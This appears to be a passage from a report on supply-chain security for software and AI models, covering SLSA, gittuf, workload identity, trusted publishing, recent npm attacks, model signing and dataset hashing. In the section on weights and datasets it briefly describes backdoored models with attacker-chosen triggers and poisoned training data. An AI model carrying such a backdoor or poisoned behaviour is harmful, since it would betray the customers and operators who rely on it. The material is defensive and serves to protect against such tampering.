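Writing a sound layout has turned out to be difficult. In a conference session, *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-Gen Policies*, Melara and Kuppusamy (2025) reported that consumers and auditors still had trouble defining intuitive policies, and that the in-toto community was reworking how people specify them. Kuppusamy also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Even when a team has written a sound layout, an attacker can present an older one that has not yet expired, perhaps from before the team required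 a second approver. The in-toto specification (2023) therefore recommends distributing layouts through TUF.

### SLSA and the Build track

The in-toto specification lets an owner write a terrible layout, and leaves it to other tools to flag such problems. Its example is a layout with no code review and a build on an untrusted server. SLSA fills part of this gap with fixed, numbered levels that a customer can ask for. It groups the levels into separate tracks and suggests in-toto's statement format for the evidence.

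The Build track covers how source code becomes a package. At Level 1 the build produces provenance. At Level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it, and at Level 3 that service is hardened so that one build cannot interfere with another or reach the signing key. SLSA's example is the attack on Codecov, a code-testing company, in which the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage from which customers downloaded. Provenance would have shown customers who checked it that the file had not come from the expected build.

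A well-kept permission matrix should also have prevented that upload, but SLSA describes such configurations as "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because people receive more access than they need and someone always ends up on the list by accident. It offers no figures, but few are needed to justify having both controls, since a signed record is still useful when the matrix is wrong.

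A Build level applies to one package, but not to the components inside it. It also does not measure the quality of the package's code.

### Four roles and four levels for source code

Version 1.2 of SLSA has a Source track, which covers changes to the code before any build. It defines four roles, including the *administrator* and the *trusted robot* mentioned earlier. A *trusted person* is a human whom the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes. An *untrusted person* may be able to read the code, propose changes and review them, but is not allowed to approve them.

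An outside expert can therefore review a change to the cleaning script and find a serious flaw, but that review does not count towards approval. Only a trusted person can approve, and a trusted person is human by definition, so an AI agent's review does not count either.

The levels build on one another. The "host" in this table is the platform that stores the code and controls changes to it.

| Source level | What it requires | What the billing team could then show a customer |
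|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system gives every revision a permanent identifier | Exactly which text of the cleaning script an identifier refers to |
| 2 | The host keeps an unbroken history and issues provenance at the time of each change | Who changed the script, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | The host enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches and tags | That, for example, every change passed its tests first |
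| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch | That no single person changed the script |

The host also issues a summary attestation giving each revision's level, so a customer does not have to read the full history. Version 1.2 describes four levels but lists only Levels 0 to 3 as permitted values in that summary, which looks like an oversight.

The Source track also restricts changes to history. A branch may move only to a revision that descends from the current one, so nobody can overwrite earlier work. Nobody may move or delete a tag, the fixed name of a release such as "v1.2.3". An organisation may erase content from the history only for legal or privacy reasons, and SLSA recommends that the host require an administrator and at least one other trusted person to do it.

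### The two-party rules

At Level 4, two trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters the protected branch. If a trusted person uploads the change, a different trusted person must review it. If anyone else uploads it, two trusted persons must review it.

Suppose the engineer proposes a change to the cleaning script, the release manager approves it, and the engineer then edits two more lines. Under the *final revision* rule, the release manager must review those lines as well. Otherwise someone with the engineer's credential could get approval for a harmless change and add a harmful one afterwards.

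With *context-specific approval*, the release manager approves a change for one context, usually one branch of one repository. A change that is fine on an experimental branch, where the script runs on invented conversations, might expose customers' details on the main branch, so moving it there requires another review. SLSA leaves each project to define its contexts, and allows for well-understood automatic merges such as creating a release branch.

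The host also has to make *informed review* possible by showing reviewers clearly what accepting a change will produce. For text this means a line-by-line comparison, which works well for a system prompt or a threshold. For other files, SLSA only recommends a form that humans can interpret, for example by displaying images. A reviewer who sees only that a binary file has changed has little basis for judging the change.

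Two-party review was controversial within SLSA, and disagreement had postponed it. In April 2025 three SLSA contributors proposed making it the top level, arguing that it was the strongest control available against many ways of tampering with source code. Companies often enable it among their first controls, and a project with a single maintainer can still reach Level 3 without it. To reduce the burden further, the contributors suggested that reviewers focus on security rather than details such as variable names.

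### Continuity and the exception for robots

An administrator who can switch a rule off could do so for ten minutes, push a change and switch it back on. *Control continuity*, the requirement that a claim of protection start afresh after any lapse, is meant to make this visible. If the team turns on two-party review on 1 March and an administrator suspends it on 9 June to rush out a fix, the team can claim protection only from the date review resumes, not from 1 March.

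A customer might still miss the lapse, because the summary attestation can give the latest revision's level without including how long the team has kept the controls running. SLSA lists adding this duration as a possible future change. For now, a customer who wants to check 9 June has to read the detailed provenance.

An organisation may also grant a trusted robot a *perpetual exception* from a policy, which can let it merge changes without review by two people. SLSA's examples are programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a GitHub service that updates the outside components a project uses. The exception spares people from approving what may be dozens of routine changes a week.

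As with the coding agent, the definition of a trusted robot does not cover the robot's inputs. If a component's owner publishes a malicious version, an update robot with a standing exception could merge it while working as designed. The team would do better to limit the exception to particular folders or components, because the rule doesn't make it expire.

### Enforcing the rules without trusting the host

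All the evidence in the Source track comes from the host, so a customer has to trust the host. Git, the most widely used version control system, only partly protects developers against a dishonest host. Developers can sign individual revisions, but as *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains, Git does not sign the pointer that makes one revision the current state of a branch. A hostile server can move the pointer back to a revision from before a security fix, and signature checks will still pass because the old revision's signature is genuine.

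gittuf is designed to deal with this. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, describe how it stores the rules, the approvals and a log of every change inside the repository, all signed, so that anybody with a copy can check them. SLSA names gittuf as one way to manage identities and protect branches.

A gittuf rule has a threshold, like a step in an in-toto layout. The billing team might require any two of the engineer, the release manager and the security engineer to approve each change to the system prompts folder. Changing the rules can also require several signatures, so that no administrator can suspend a rule alone. An owner can delegate the rules for a single folder to someone else, who can then add people to that folder but has no control over any other.

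Each time a developer sends changes to the host, their software adds to the log a signed entry that includes the hash of the previous entry. If the host drops a developer's entry, that developer's copy of the log no longer matches everyone else's, and the host cannot write a replacement without the developer's key.

A reviewer approves a change by signing a statement that contains the branch name, the branch's current revision, and a hash of all the files as they will be after the change. If anyone edits a file after the approval, the hash no longer matches. The branch name prevents anyone from reusing the approval on another branch, and the recorded revision prevents anyone from reusing it later to roll the branch back. A colleague can therefore check SLSA's rules on final revisions and context on their own laptop.

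When a developer's software finds a change that breaks the rules, it can add an entry revoking that change and restore the last valid files. It also revokes every later change to the same branch, even valid ones, because they build on the bad one. The developers then reapply the valid changes by hand. This requires only one honest participant with permission to send changes, though the bad change may be available for a while before that person's software runs the check. An automatic release process can avoid the delay by running the same check before using the code.

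Yelgundhalli and colleagues compared gittuf with seven past attacks and concluded that it would have protected against all of them. In one, from 2018, an attacker took over an administrator's GitHub account at Gentoo, a Linux project, shut out every developer and pushed malicious changes. With gittuf, one administrator's password would not have been enough if the project had set its thresholds above one. Like the in-toto figures, these conclusions are the designers' own judgement after the event. Their measurements of storage and speed are firmer. On the repositories of Git itself and of Kubernetes, a very large project, gittuf added less than 4 per cent to storage and took under 0.6 seconds to check each set of changes.

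Every developer on a project must use gittuf for its full guarantees to hold, and the host still decides who may send changes at all. Yelgundhalli and colleagues also set aside the attack in which the host keeps serving an old copy, because they expect developers to talk to one another and notice almost immediately. This assumption seems reasonable for a team of people but weaker for an unattended training job that fetches its scripts overnight.

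When the 2025 paper appeared, several open-source projects were using gittuf and Bloomberg was trialling it. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* records that the foundation has since promoted gittuf to the incubating stage.

### Valid signatures on a bad decision

Suppose several hundred people write to the billing assistant and falsely claim that the company has promised them refunds. The cleaning script keeps the conversations. The evaluation lead looks at a sample, sees nothing odd and signs for the dataset. The training job signs for the adapter, which scores 93 because none of the test questions concerns promised refunds, and two people approve it. Every check in the layout passes, and the company releases an assistant that grants refunds the company never promised.

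None of the systems above claims to prevent this. The in-toto specification excludes cases where a participant follows every step but unwittingly introduces a flaw, and it assumes that two developers will not collude or fall for the same deception. SLSA aims for changes that reflect what the organisation intends, but intent is hard to define, so it requires approval by two authorised representatives instead. Two people can meet that requirement without reviewing the change carefully. The signed records help afterwards, because the team can trace the faulty adapter to its dataset and see who signed for it.

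A signature also proves only that someone used a particular key. gittuf accepts both stored keys and identities from Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an existing login. Anyone who steals a developer's key can sign as that developer. The Source track has a similar weakness because hosts often accept bearer tokens. Under version 1.2, an attacker with the tokens of two trusted persons could upload a change as one and approve it as the other, and the host would record a proper two-party review. SLSA lists a ban on bearer tokens among its ideas for future versions.

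## Short-lived workload identities in place of stored keys, from 2020

A stolen key is useful for as long as other systems accept it, and many programs have kept the same key for years. Two attacks drew attention to build systems, the servers that turn source code into finished software, and to the keys stored on them. In 2020 intruders planted a program on the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. Whenever the server compiled the company's main product, the program replaced one source file with an altered version. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

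In 2021 an attacker used a leaked credential to replace a script that Codecov's customers ran inside their own pipelines. For about two months, the script sent the attacker each job's settings, including any passwords and keys stored there. The customers would have lost far less if their jobs had held no long-lived keys. That would not have helped SolarWinds, whose server signed tampered code with the legitimate key.

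### A signed description of the job

A job does not need a stored key if a reliable service can confirm its identity. The build platform, which runs the job, can do this because it has a record of the repository and branch the job came from. It can send these details through OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use to let people log in with an account from another company. GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, has offered this since 2021.

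For an upload to a model registry, the exchange goes as follows:

1. In advance, the team gives the registry a rule that names the platform it trusts and the job that may upload.
2. The job asks the platform for a token. GitHub issues one only if the job's instructions include that permission.
3. The platform writes a set of *claims* about the job into the token and signs it.
4. The registry checks the signature and compares the claims with the rule.
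5. If they match, the registry returns a credential of its own that expires within minutes.

The *issuer* claim names the platform that signed the token. The *audience* is the service for which the job requested it, and the *subject* identifies the job by combining its repository with whatever started it. On GitHub, further claims give the branch, the workflow (the file containing the job's instructions) and the environment, a named group of settings to which a team can attach conditions such as human approval. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* describes the same exchange, generally called workload identity federation (WIF), for access to its Claude models. The billing team's evaluation job could therefore call Claude without a stored key.

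The order of the checks matters, and a guide for OpenSSF by Larson of the Python Software Foundation, last updated in May 2025, describes the order PyPI uses. PyPI first reads the issuer from the unverified token to learn whose public keys to fetch, then discards what it read. It verifies the signature and the dates, then the audience, and last the claims about the repository and workflow. Without the audience check, any other service that received a job's token could present it to PyPI and impersonate the job. Larson also warns registries not to rely on issuer, subject and audience alone, because on many platforms they are not enough to establish trust.

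### A rule for the training job

Suppose the billing team runs its training job through GitHub Actions. In simplified notation, the registry's rule might look like this:

```
rule   upload an adapter

accept a token if
  issuer       = GitHub Actions
  audience     = billing-registry
  subject      = repo:billing-co@123456/assistant@456789
                 :environment:training
  branch       = main
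  workflow     = train.yml, as it stands on main

then return a credential that can
  create one adapter, and nothing else
  for 10 minutes
```

The numbers in the subject are permanent IDs that GitHub assigns to the owner and the repository. When a job uses an environment, the subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch, so the branch has its own line. The registry would treat some likely requests as follows.

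| Request to upload an adapter | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The training workflow runs on the main branch | None, so the registry issues the credential |
| The engineer runs the same workflow on an experimental branch | Branch |
| The coding agent proposes a change, which starts a test run | Subject, which ends differently for a proposed change |
| Another service presents a token that the training job sent it | Audience |
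| A stranger creates a new repository under the team's old name | Subject, because the numbers differ |
| A thief uses yesterday's token | Expiry date |

The rule lets the registry check one entry of the permission matrix, the training job's right to create an adapter, without sharing a secret with the job. It also makes the workflow file more valuable to an attacker, because anyone who can change `train.yml` on the main branch can decide what the holder of this identity does. The team should therefore require two people to approve changes to the file on that branch.

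Training may take hours, so the job should request its token only when it is ready to upload. A second rule with the same conditions could let it read its inputs at the start. A large upload can still outlast a short-lived token. In July 2026 large uploads to PyPI began to time out after five minutes. The maintainers of a common publishing tool at the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) concluded that GitHub had apparently cut the life of its tokens from ten minutes to five, but could not get GitHub to confirm it. At 50 megabytes a second, a 200-megabyte adapter uploads in four seconds, but 20 gigabytes of full weights take nearly seven minutes. A team that releases full weights should allow for the upload time when it sets the lifetime of the registry's credential.

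### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Some programs do not run on a build platform. The billing team's deployment software runs all day on the company's own servers, and no outside service started it or can describe it. SPIFFE, the workload identity framework mentioned earlier, covers such programs. It gives each one a name made up of a trust domain (usually the organisation) and a path such as `/deployment`. The program proves its name with a signed token or with a certificate and its matching private key.

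SPIRE is software that issues these identities through a central server and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI. It first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. Deployment software can then request an identity without presenting a credential. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process, and collects facts such as the user account it runs under and the hash of its container image (the packaged program and everything it needs). If these facts match entries that an administrator wrote beforehand, the software receives a certificate, which lasts an hour by default and which the helper renews before it expires.

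This deals with the problem that a program needs a first password to open a password store. It also has an advantage over GitHub's bearer tokens, the same type as those stolen from LiteLLM, because a stolen certificate is useless without its private key.

SPIRE itself then becomes the target. An intruder who controls a machine's operating system can falsify the facts the helper collects, and so obtain any identity that the entries allow on that machine. An intruder who controls the central server can issue any identity in the organisation. Somebody also has to run that server, and a team of five whose jobs all run on one build platform probably does not need it.

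### Signing without a lasting key

In the systems for signing steps, each signer had a key to protect for months or years. Sigstore lets a signer make a new key for every signature:

1. The signing program creates a pair of keys in memory.
2. It sends the public key, with the job's OpenID Connect token, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
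4. The program signs the artefact, records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit, and deletes the private key.

The certificate will have expired when someone checks the signature a year later, but the check still passes if the log shows that the program signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Anybody with an account can obtain a valid Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature from an unknown repository provides little assurance. The person checking must therefore also specify whose signature to expect.

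An attacker cannot steal a deleted key, but one who takes over the job or login behind it can get a new key and sign under that identity. A team that watches the public log can notice signatures it did not make. The log also permanently publishes the email address of anyone who signs with an email login, and it shows outsiders how often a company releases software, which the company may not want. Teams can use the same method to sign models.

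### Trusted publishing at PyPI and npm

Public package registries, which call the exchange *trusted publishing*, have brought it to far more people than any private system has. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, made it generally available in July 2025. A maintainer tells the registry in advance which repository and workflow may publish a package. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, listed the details for its own platform as the owner, repository, workflow filename and environment.

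Adoption at PyPI has been quick. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped to design the feature, counted over 19,000 projects that had set it up by November 2024 (*Attestations*, 2024). At the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using it and said that over 20 per cent of the year's file uploads had come through it. The monthly share rose from about 10 per cent in February 2024 to over 25 per cent by October 2025, according to a session description for Open Source Summit North America (2026), though most uploads that month still relied on some other credential.

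Convenience probably explains much of the growth. After npm extended trusted publishing to the build platform CircleCI in April 2026, Optimism, a blockchain software company, replaced three steps for handling a stored key with one that fetches a token. The credential covers a single package, and the job discards it after use. PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool also get signed attestations by default, because signing through Sigstore uses the same OpenID Connect tokens. When PyPI made attestations generally available, just over 5 per cent of its 360 most popular projects were already publishing them.

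The feature is still spreading. On 30 November 2026, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed adding it to Apple's Swift package manager, which supports only long-lived registry credentials.

Old tokens still work after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing at npm. According to npm's documentation, the registry accepts uploads from the authorised workflow "in addition to" those made with ordinary tokens. The maintainer has to forbid tokens in a separate setting, and should then revoke any that remain. Until then, a thief with an old token can still publish. Others may notice, because the new version will lack the usual trusted-publishing record, and GitHub reports that the open-source community investigates packages that suddenly stop using the feature.

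### SlugFest and reusable names

In 2026 Bloom Security found a flaw in how npm identified the GitHub repositories allowed to publish a package. GitHub gives each repository a name, such as `billing-co/assistant`, and a permanent number. If the owner renames or deletes the repository, somebody else may be able to take the name, but not the number. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm recorded the name and did not check the number. Whoever took over an abandoned name could therefore publish the package the old owner had linked to it, without stealing anything. Bloom called the flaw SlugFest, after "slug", GitHub's word for the name.

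Authentication worked correctly, since the token was genuine and accurately described the new repository, including its number. The mistake was in the rule, which identified the trusted party by a name that party could lose. A customer who checked only the name in a signed build record would not have detected the new repository either.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. They averaged several hundred downloads each, so most were not popular, but one compromised package can do a lot of damage if a widely used package depends on it. Bloom confirmed the flaw on its own package and repositories. Nobody knows whether an attacker had exploited the flaw before then.

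The accounts differ on which packages were at risk. Zorz's description could apply to any package whose repository name had become free. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds the condition that the linked repository had never published a version to npm. The narrower account fits better with Bloom's explanation that npm stored the address instead of the number "at least until a version is first published".

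npm had the information it needed to avoid the flaw. GitHub (2023) announced in January of that year that its tokens would include the permanent numbers of repositories and owners. Larson's guide, last updated two months before npm's launch, warned that people could abuse rules that rely on names alone. Its remedy was for the registry to look up the number when the maintainer types in the name, and to store both.

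GitHub chose a different remedy, which it announced on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June. A new rule now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes something, and the first successful release ties the rule to the permanent number. This removes most of the risk, since few owners will give up a name within two days of setting up a rule for it. Storing the number at the start would have removed the rest. GitHub did not make clear in its statement whether the fix tied older rules, whose repositories had already published, to their numbers.

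Cloud services that accept GitHub's tokens had a similar weakness, because the standard subject claim contained only names. GitHub (2026) added the numbers for every repository created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. It first joined name and number with a hyphen, which BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes as almost undoing the protection, and then switched to the @ sign. Older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, so many existing rules still depend on names. Microsoft advises customers with such rules to add a new rule beside the old one, test it, and then delete the old one (Entra Diff, *Microsoft Entra*), though the deletion is easy to forget because everything works without it.

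Bloom argues that AI coding agents make such flaws more dangerous because the agents install packages with little human review. From its records of dozens of organisations, it estimates that agents directly install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's machine. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing an affected package. Bloom sells this kind of protection, so its estimates need independent support.

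### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026 the security company Socket reported ten malicious versions of an npm package that generates code for web applications. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). When a malicious package has valid provenance, the attacker most likely gained use of an identity that npm had good reason to trust. Two attacks earlier that year had shown different ways this can happen.

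In the first, in May, the attacker's code ran inside the genuine release job of TanStack, a family of web-development packages. An outsider had planted the code in a cache that the release job shared with less trusted jobs, and the release job loaded it (SLSA, 2026). The code then took the job's token from memory and used it to publish to npm. Every claim in the token was true, including the repository, branch and workflow, but the identity belonged to the job as a whole, so any code running inside the job could use it. TanStack's job was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and was in a similar position to the SolarWinds build server.

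The token's short life did not stop the attacker, who was present while it was valid. npm says in its documentation that such tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but the TanStack attack shows that this claim is too strong. The billing team's rule would not have caught an attack like this either. The team would have to control what enters the training job, for example by giving it a cache that no other job can write to.

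The second attack, on 1 June, affected more than 30 npm packages belonging to Red Hat. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account ran a counterfeit release workflow from temporary branches. The attacker did not touch the main branch, so its protections did not apply and Red Hat's reviewers had no chance to approve or reject the workflow. npm accepted the workflow's tokens, and the packages carried valid provenance. SafeDep's *Trusted Relationship* explains that npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch.

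A stricter rule could have helped here. The billing team's rule would reject a token from a temporary branch. npm's form has no field for the branch, but a maintainer can name a GitHub environment, which the team can restrict to chosen branches. An attacker with an ordinary developer's account could not then publish from an unreviewed branch, although one with an administrator's account could change the environment's settings first.

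npm now also lets a maintainer separate the right to create a release from the right to approve it. Under *staged publishing*, the workflow can only submit a version, and a maintainer must approve it with a second proof of identity before the public can install it. npm refuses to accept a job's token for the approval. This puts a person between a hijacked job and the public, though the person still has to notice what is wrong with the package.

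The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, goes further and ranks publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong personal authentication, as the most secure method for many projects, especially security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers. It argues that build pipelines have more opaque parts, that a named publisher is easier to audit, and that failures do less damage. TanStack's experience supports the point about opaque parts. However, a maintainer's laptop is also a complicated machine that runs other people's code, and a package published from it lacks the build record customers need to compare it with its source. For a small project, staged publishing seems the better compromise because it keeps the build record and a named publisher.

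### What practitioners said in September 2025

Some practitioners had identified workload identity as a weak point before these attacks. On 15 September 2025 three researchers from the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), which the US National Science Foundation funds, held a one-day summit with ten practitioners from eight companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants voted on the topics beforehand and that a researcher led each session from a set of opening questions. Under the Chatham House Rule, anyone could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The three researchers took notes, a doctoral student among them drafted the report, and all the participants reviewed it before publication.

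In the session on build systems, participants described workload identity as a central gap. If a company cannot tell which workload ran a build, it has little reason to trust the result or the provenance that comes with it. Participants complained of inconsistent OpenID Connect behaviour and unclear identity models, and wanted registries to verify identity before accepting an upload. Many were also unsure how to interpret and apply SLSA's levels.

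Ten participants are too few to represent an industry, and the report doesn't say how many held each view. Because they are anonymous, readers also can't check a complaint against the company that made it. But later events support the complaint about inconsistency, since GitHub changed its subject format in 2026 and apparently shortened its tokens too. Platforms have also improved in the way participants wanted. Two months after the summit, GitHub (2025) added a claim that identifies the exact job that requested a token. Previously, a service could trace a token only to a run, which might contain several jobs.

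Participants also discussed extending build provenance to machine learning, with a signed record for each training step and a separate identity for each AI agent.

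## Extending the controls to weights, datasets and system prompts, from 2022

The line-by-line comparison that reviewers rely on for code is of little use for an adapter. Retraining can slightly change almost every number in the file, so a comparison of versions 13 and 14 would list nearly the whole file, and a reviewer could not judge any single number on its own.

Testing a model helps, but it finds only the faults the tester checks for. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) point to backdoored models, which behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. They also cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. With ordinary software, a customer can rebuild the program from source and compare the results, as Debian's rebuilders do. Retraining a large model costs far more and often produces slightly different weights even with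 the same inputs.

The approver therefore has to judge records about the file. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a kind of build that turns inputs and settings into an artefact. This let Google reuse the provenance methods it had developed for other software. The main addition is that datasets count as components, which a team must track for copyright as well as tampering.

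The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, describes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign:

- An integrity claim states that model *X* has a particular hash.
- A provenance claim states that process *P* made model *X* from inputs *I*.
- A property claim states something else about model *X*, such as its score on a test.

For the August adapter, the training job could sign the first two and the evaluation job the third. All three would refer to the hash a41f, and the two approvers would read the claims and sign for the same hash.

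A signed claim can still be false, and the coalition leaves customers to decide which signers to believe and to trust a signer less after a false claim. A company with many models to sell therefore has a reason to be honest, but the loss of trust hardly deters a thief who needs a stolen identity only once. Provenance and test scores partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Provenance may show that a backdoored model with good scores came from an unexpected dataset, while an honest mistake in training may show up only in the scores.

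### Signing a model

A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights (often split across several files), a configuration and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. If the producer signed each file separately, someone could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. For the billing assistant, a simplified version would look like this:

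```
manifest   billing-assistant adapter, version 14
  adapter.safetensors      a41f
  adapter_config.json      77b0
  tokenizer.json           e95c

signed by  billing-co/assistant, train.yml, main branch
```

The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a standard form so that the same files always produce the same text, and signs that text. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the method works for any model format and leaves the model unchanged. A company can sign with its existing certificates, an ordinary key or Sigstore.

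The order of checks matters here too. The Coalition for Secure AI tells the recipient to compare the signer's identity with a deployment policy first, then verify the signature, hash the files on disk and compare each hash with the manifest. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full release of the signing tool, in which the user must enter the expected identity and the login service that authenticates it. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for the signer granite.preview@ibm.com.

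All this has to happen before the software loads the model, because some file formats can run code during loading. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe models shared in 2023 and early 2024 that contained functions for stealing data or opening a back door on the user's machine. A signature does not make such a format safe, so the coalition suggests that a policy might also ban pickle, a common Python format with this weakness, regardless of who signed the file.

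The coalition wants producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. A second signature at publication is still useful as a record of who decided to publish. Recipients should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

The coalition overstates the benefits of signing. Its claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is fair, but the distributor could still supply last year's version, with its valid signature and a flaw the producer has since fixed. TUF's short-lived timestamp file guards against this, but a model signature alone does not. The coalition also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". Signing seems as likely to expose them to such claims, since a signature on a faulty model is good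 evidence of who released it.

### How many models carry a signature

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has let developers sign their uploads with GPG, an older tool that relies on long-lasting keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing keys is tedious and signing slows the upload. The newer format removes much of that work.

NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue and, according to the coalition, has done so for every model it has published there since March 2025. IBM describes its own signatures as experimental. Signatures can't stop anyone unless customers check them, and these two examples don't show how many customers do, or what share of public models is signed.

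The coalition also sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs the finished files. At the second, it links each signature to the signatures of the models and other components it started from. At the third, software compares detailed claims about training and testing with the company's policy. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025, it did not yet support extra fields, so on its own it offered little beyond the first level.

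The billing team would need the second level, because an adapter works only in combination with base weights. The same adapter on a different base could produce quite different answers for customers, even though its hash had not changed. The approvers should therefore sign for the hashes of both the adapter and the base weights.

### Sentry and the cost of checking at every load

Hashing a large file takes time, so teams are tempted to check it once and then trust their own storage. Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion weights. It took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, because the usual method must finish each block of the file before starting the next.

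Their system, Sentry, moves the work to the graphics processor (GPU) that is about to run the model. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. GPT2-XL has roughly a million blocks, so this takes about 21 rounds.

A model's layers are usually scattered around the GPU's memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

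| Method | Extra memory for GPT2-XL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all layers into one continuous block | 8,623 MB | Slightly slower than hashing in place |
| Hash each layer separately | 54 MB | Usually the slowest, but gives a hash for every layer |
| Hash the layers in place, using a table of their locations | 54 MB | Fastest in most tests |

Hashing in place was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the ordinary processor. The largest gain, on GPT2-XL with the SHA3 algorithm, would cut the hashing time from 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the gain was at most about 30-fold on the main test machine. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds.

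The slower, layer-by-layer method may be the most useful for approval. If a contractor says it retrained only the last four layers of a model, separate hashes for each layer would let the release manager confirm that the other layers are unchanged. This is about as close as weights come to a line-by-line comparison, but it would not show what the retrained layers do.

The advantage over a well-configured signing tool is probably smaller than the speed-ups suggest, because the comparison was with sequential hashing. OMS lets a producer hash many files in parallel, and the coalition suggests splitting very large files as well. Gan and Ghodsi also tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and at the rate they measured, an ordinary processor would need about seven minutes to hash it. The billing team could easily accept that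 delay once a month, but it would be too long for a company that starts new servers all day to keep up with demand, though that company's models may also be spread over several GPUs, which the published tests did not cover.

Sentry also assumes that the machine doing the check is honest. An intruder who controls the server can skip the check and load anything.

### Datasets

Training data can be corrupted before anyone in the company sees it. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that an attacker can buy an expired address from such a list and change what it delivers. Chaudhuri and colleagues also warn about people who deliberately mislabel examples and about bugs in data-cleaning programs. They want a record of every cleaning step, which they call lineage, because each step produces a new dataset.

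A single hash of the final file is awkward to use, since training software shuffles the examples and may mix several suppliers' data. Sentry deals with this through *lattice hashing*, which adds up the hashes of the individual records:

*D* = *h*(*m*₁) + *h*(*m*₂) + … + *h*(*m*ₖ) mod *q*

Here *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the records and *h* is an ordinary hash function. Sentry splits each hash into 32 numbers, adds the numbers position by position across the records, and keeps the remainder of each sum after division by *q* = 65,536. The order of the records does not affect the result.

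If three records have the values 40,000, 30,000 and 9,000 at one position, their sum is 79,000, which leaves 13,464 modulo 65,536. If the customer who supplied the second record asks the company to delete that conversation, the engineer subtracts 30,000 and gets −16,536, which is equivalent to 49,000, the sum of the other two values. The engineer can then sign the new total without rehashing the rest of the data. For mixed data, Sentry keeps a separate total for each supplier and compares it with that supplier's signature.

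Gan and Ghodsi timed this on a set of small images and a set of short texts, in batches of 32. Checking took 13 per cent of the data-processing time for the images and 5 per cent for the texts, compared with 41 and 76 per cent on an ordinary processor. Checking was only 15 per cent slower with 128 suppliers than with one.

Sentry has two practical drawbacks. Its totals are complete only after the software has read the whole dataset, and by then the model has already trained on the data once, so a mismatch means throwing away the run. The totals are also short for this kind of hash, at 64 bytes. The Facebook design that Sentry adapts normally uses 2,048 bytes, to make it harder for an attacker to find a set of false records whose hashes add up to the right total. A production system would probably need the longer version and lose some of the speed.

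A hash cannot detect a bad example that was already in the dataset when the supplier signed it. In their 2024 guidance, Booth and colleagues therefore recommend both analysing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering before use and tracking its provenance where it is known.

### Approval in a model registry

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a machine-learning service called SageMaker whose registry gives every model version an approval status. Teams can use it with ready-made project templates that deploy models automatically. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* lists what each change of status then sets off:

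| Change of status | What the deployment software does |
|---|---|
| Pending to approved | Deploys this version |
| Pending to rejected | Nothing |
| Rejected to approved | Deploys this version |
| Approved to rejected | Deploys the latest version that is still approved |

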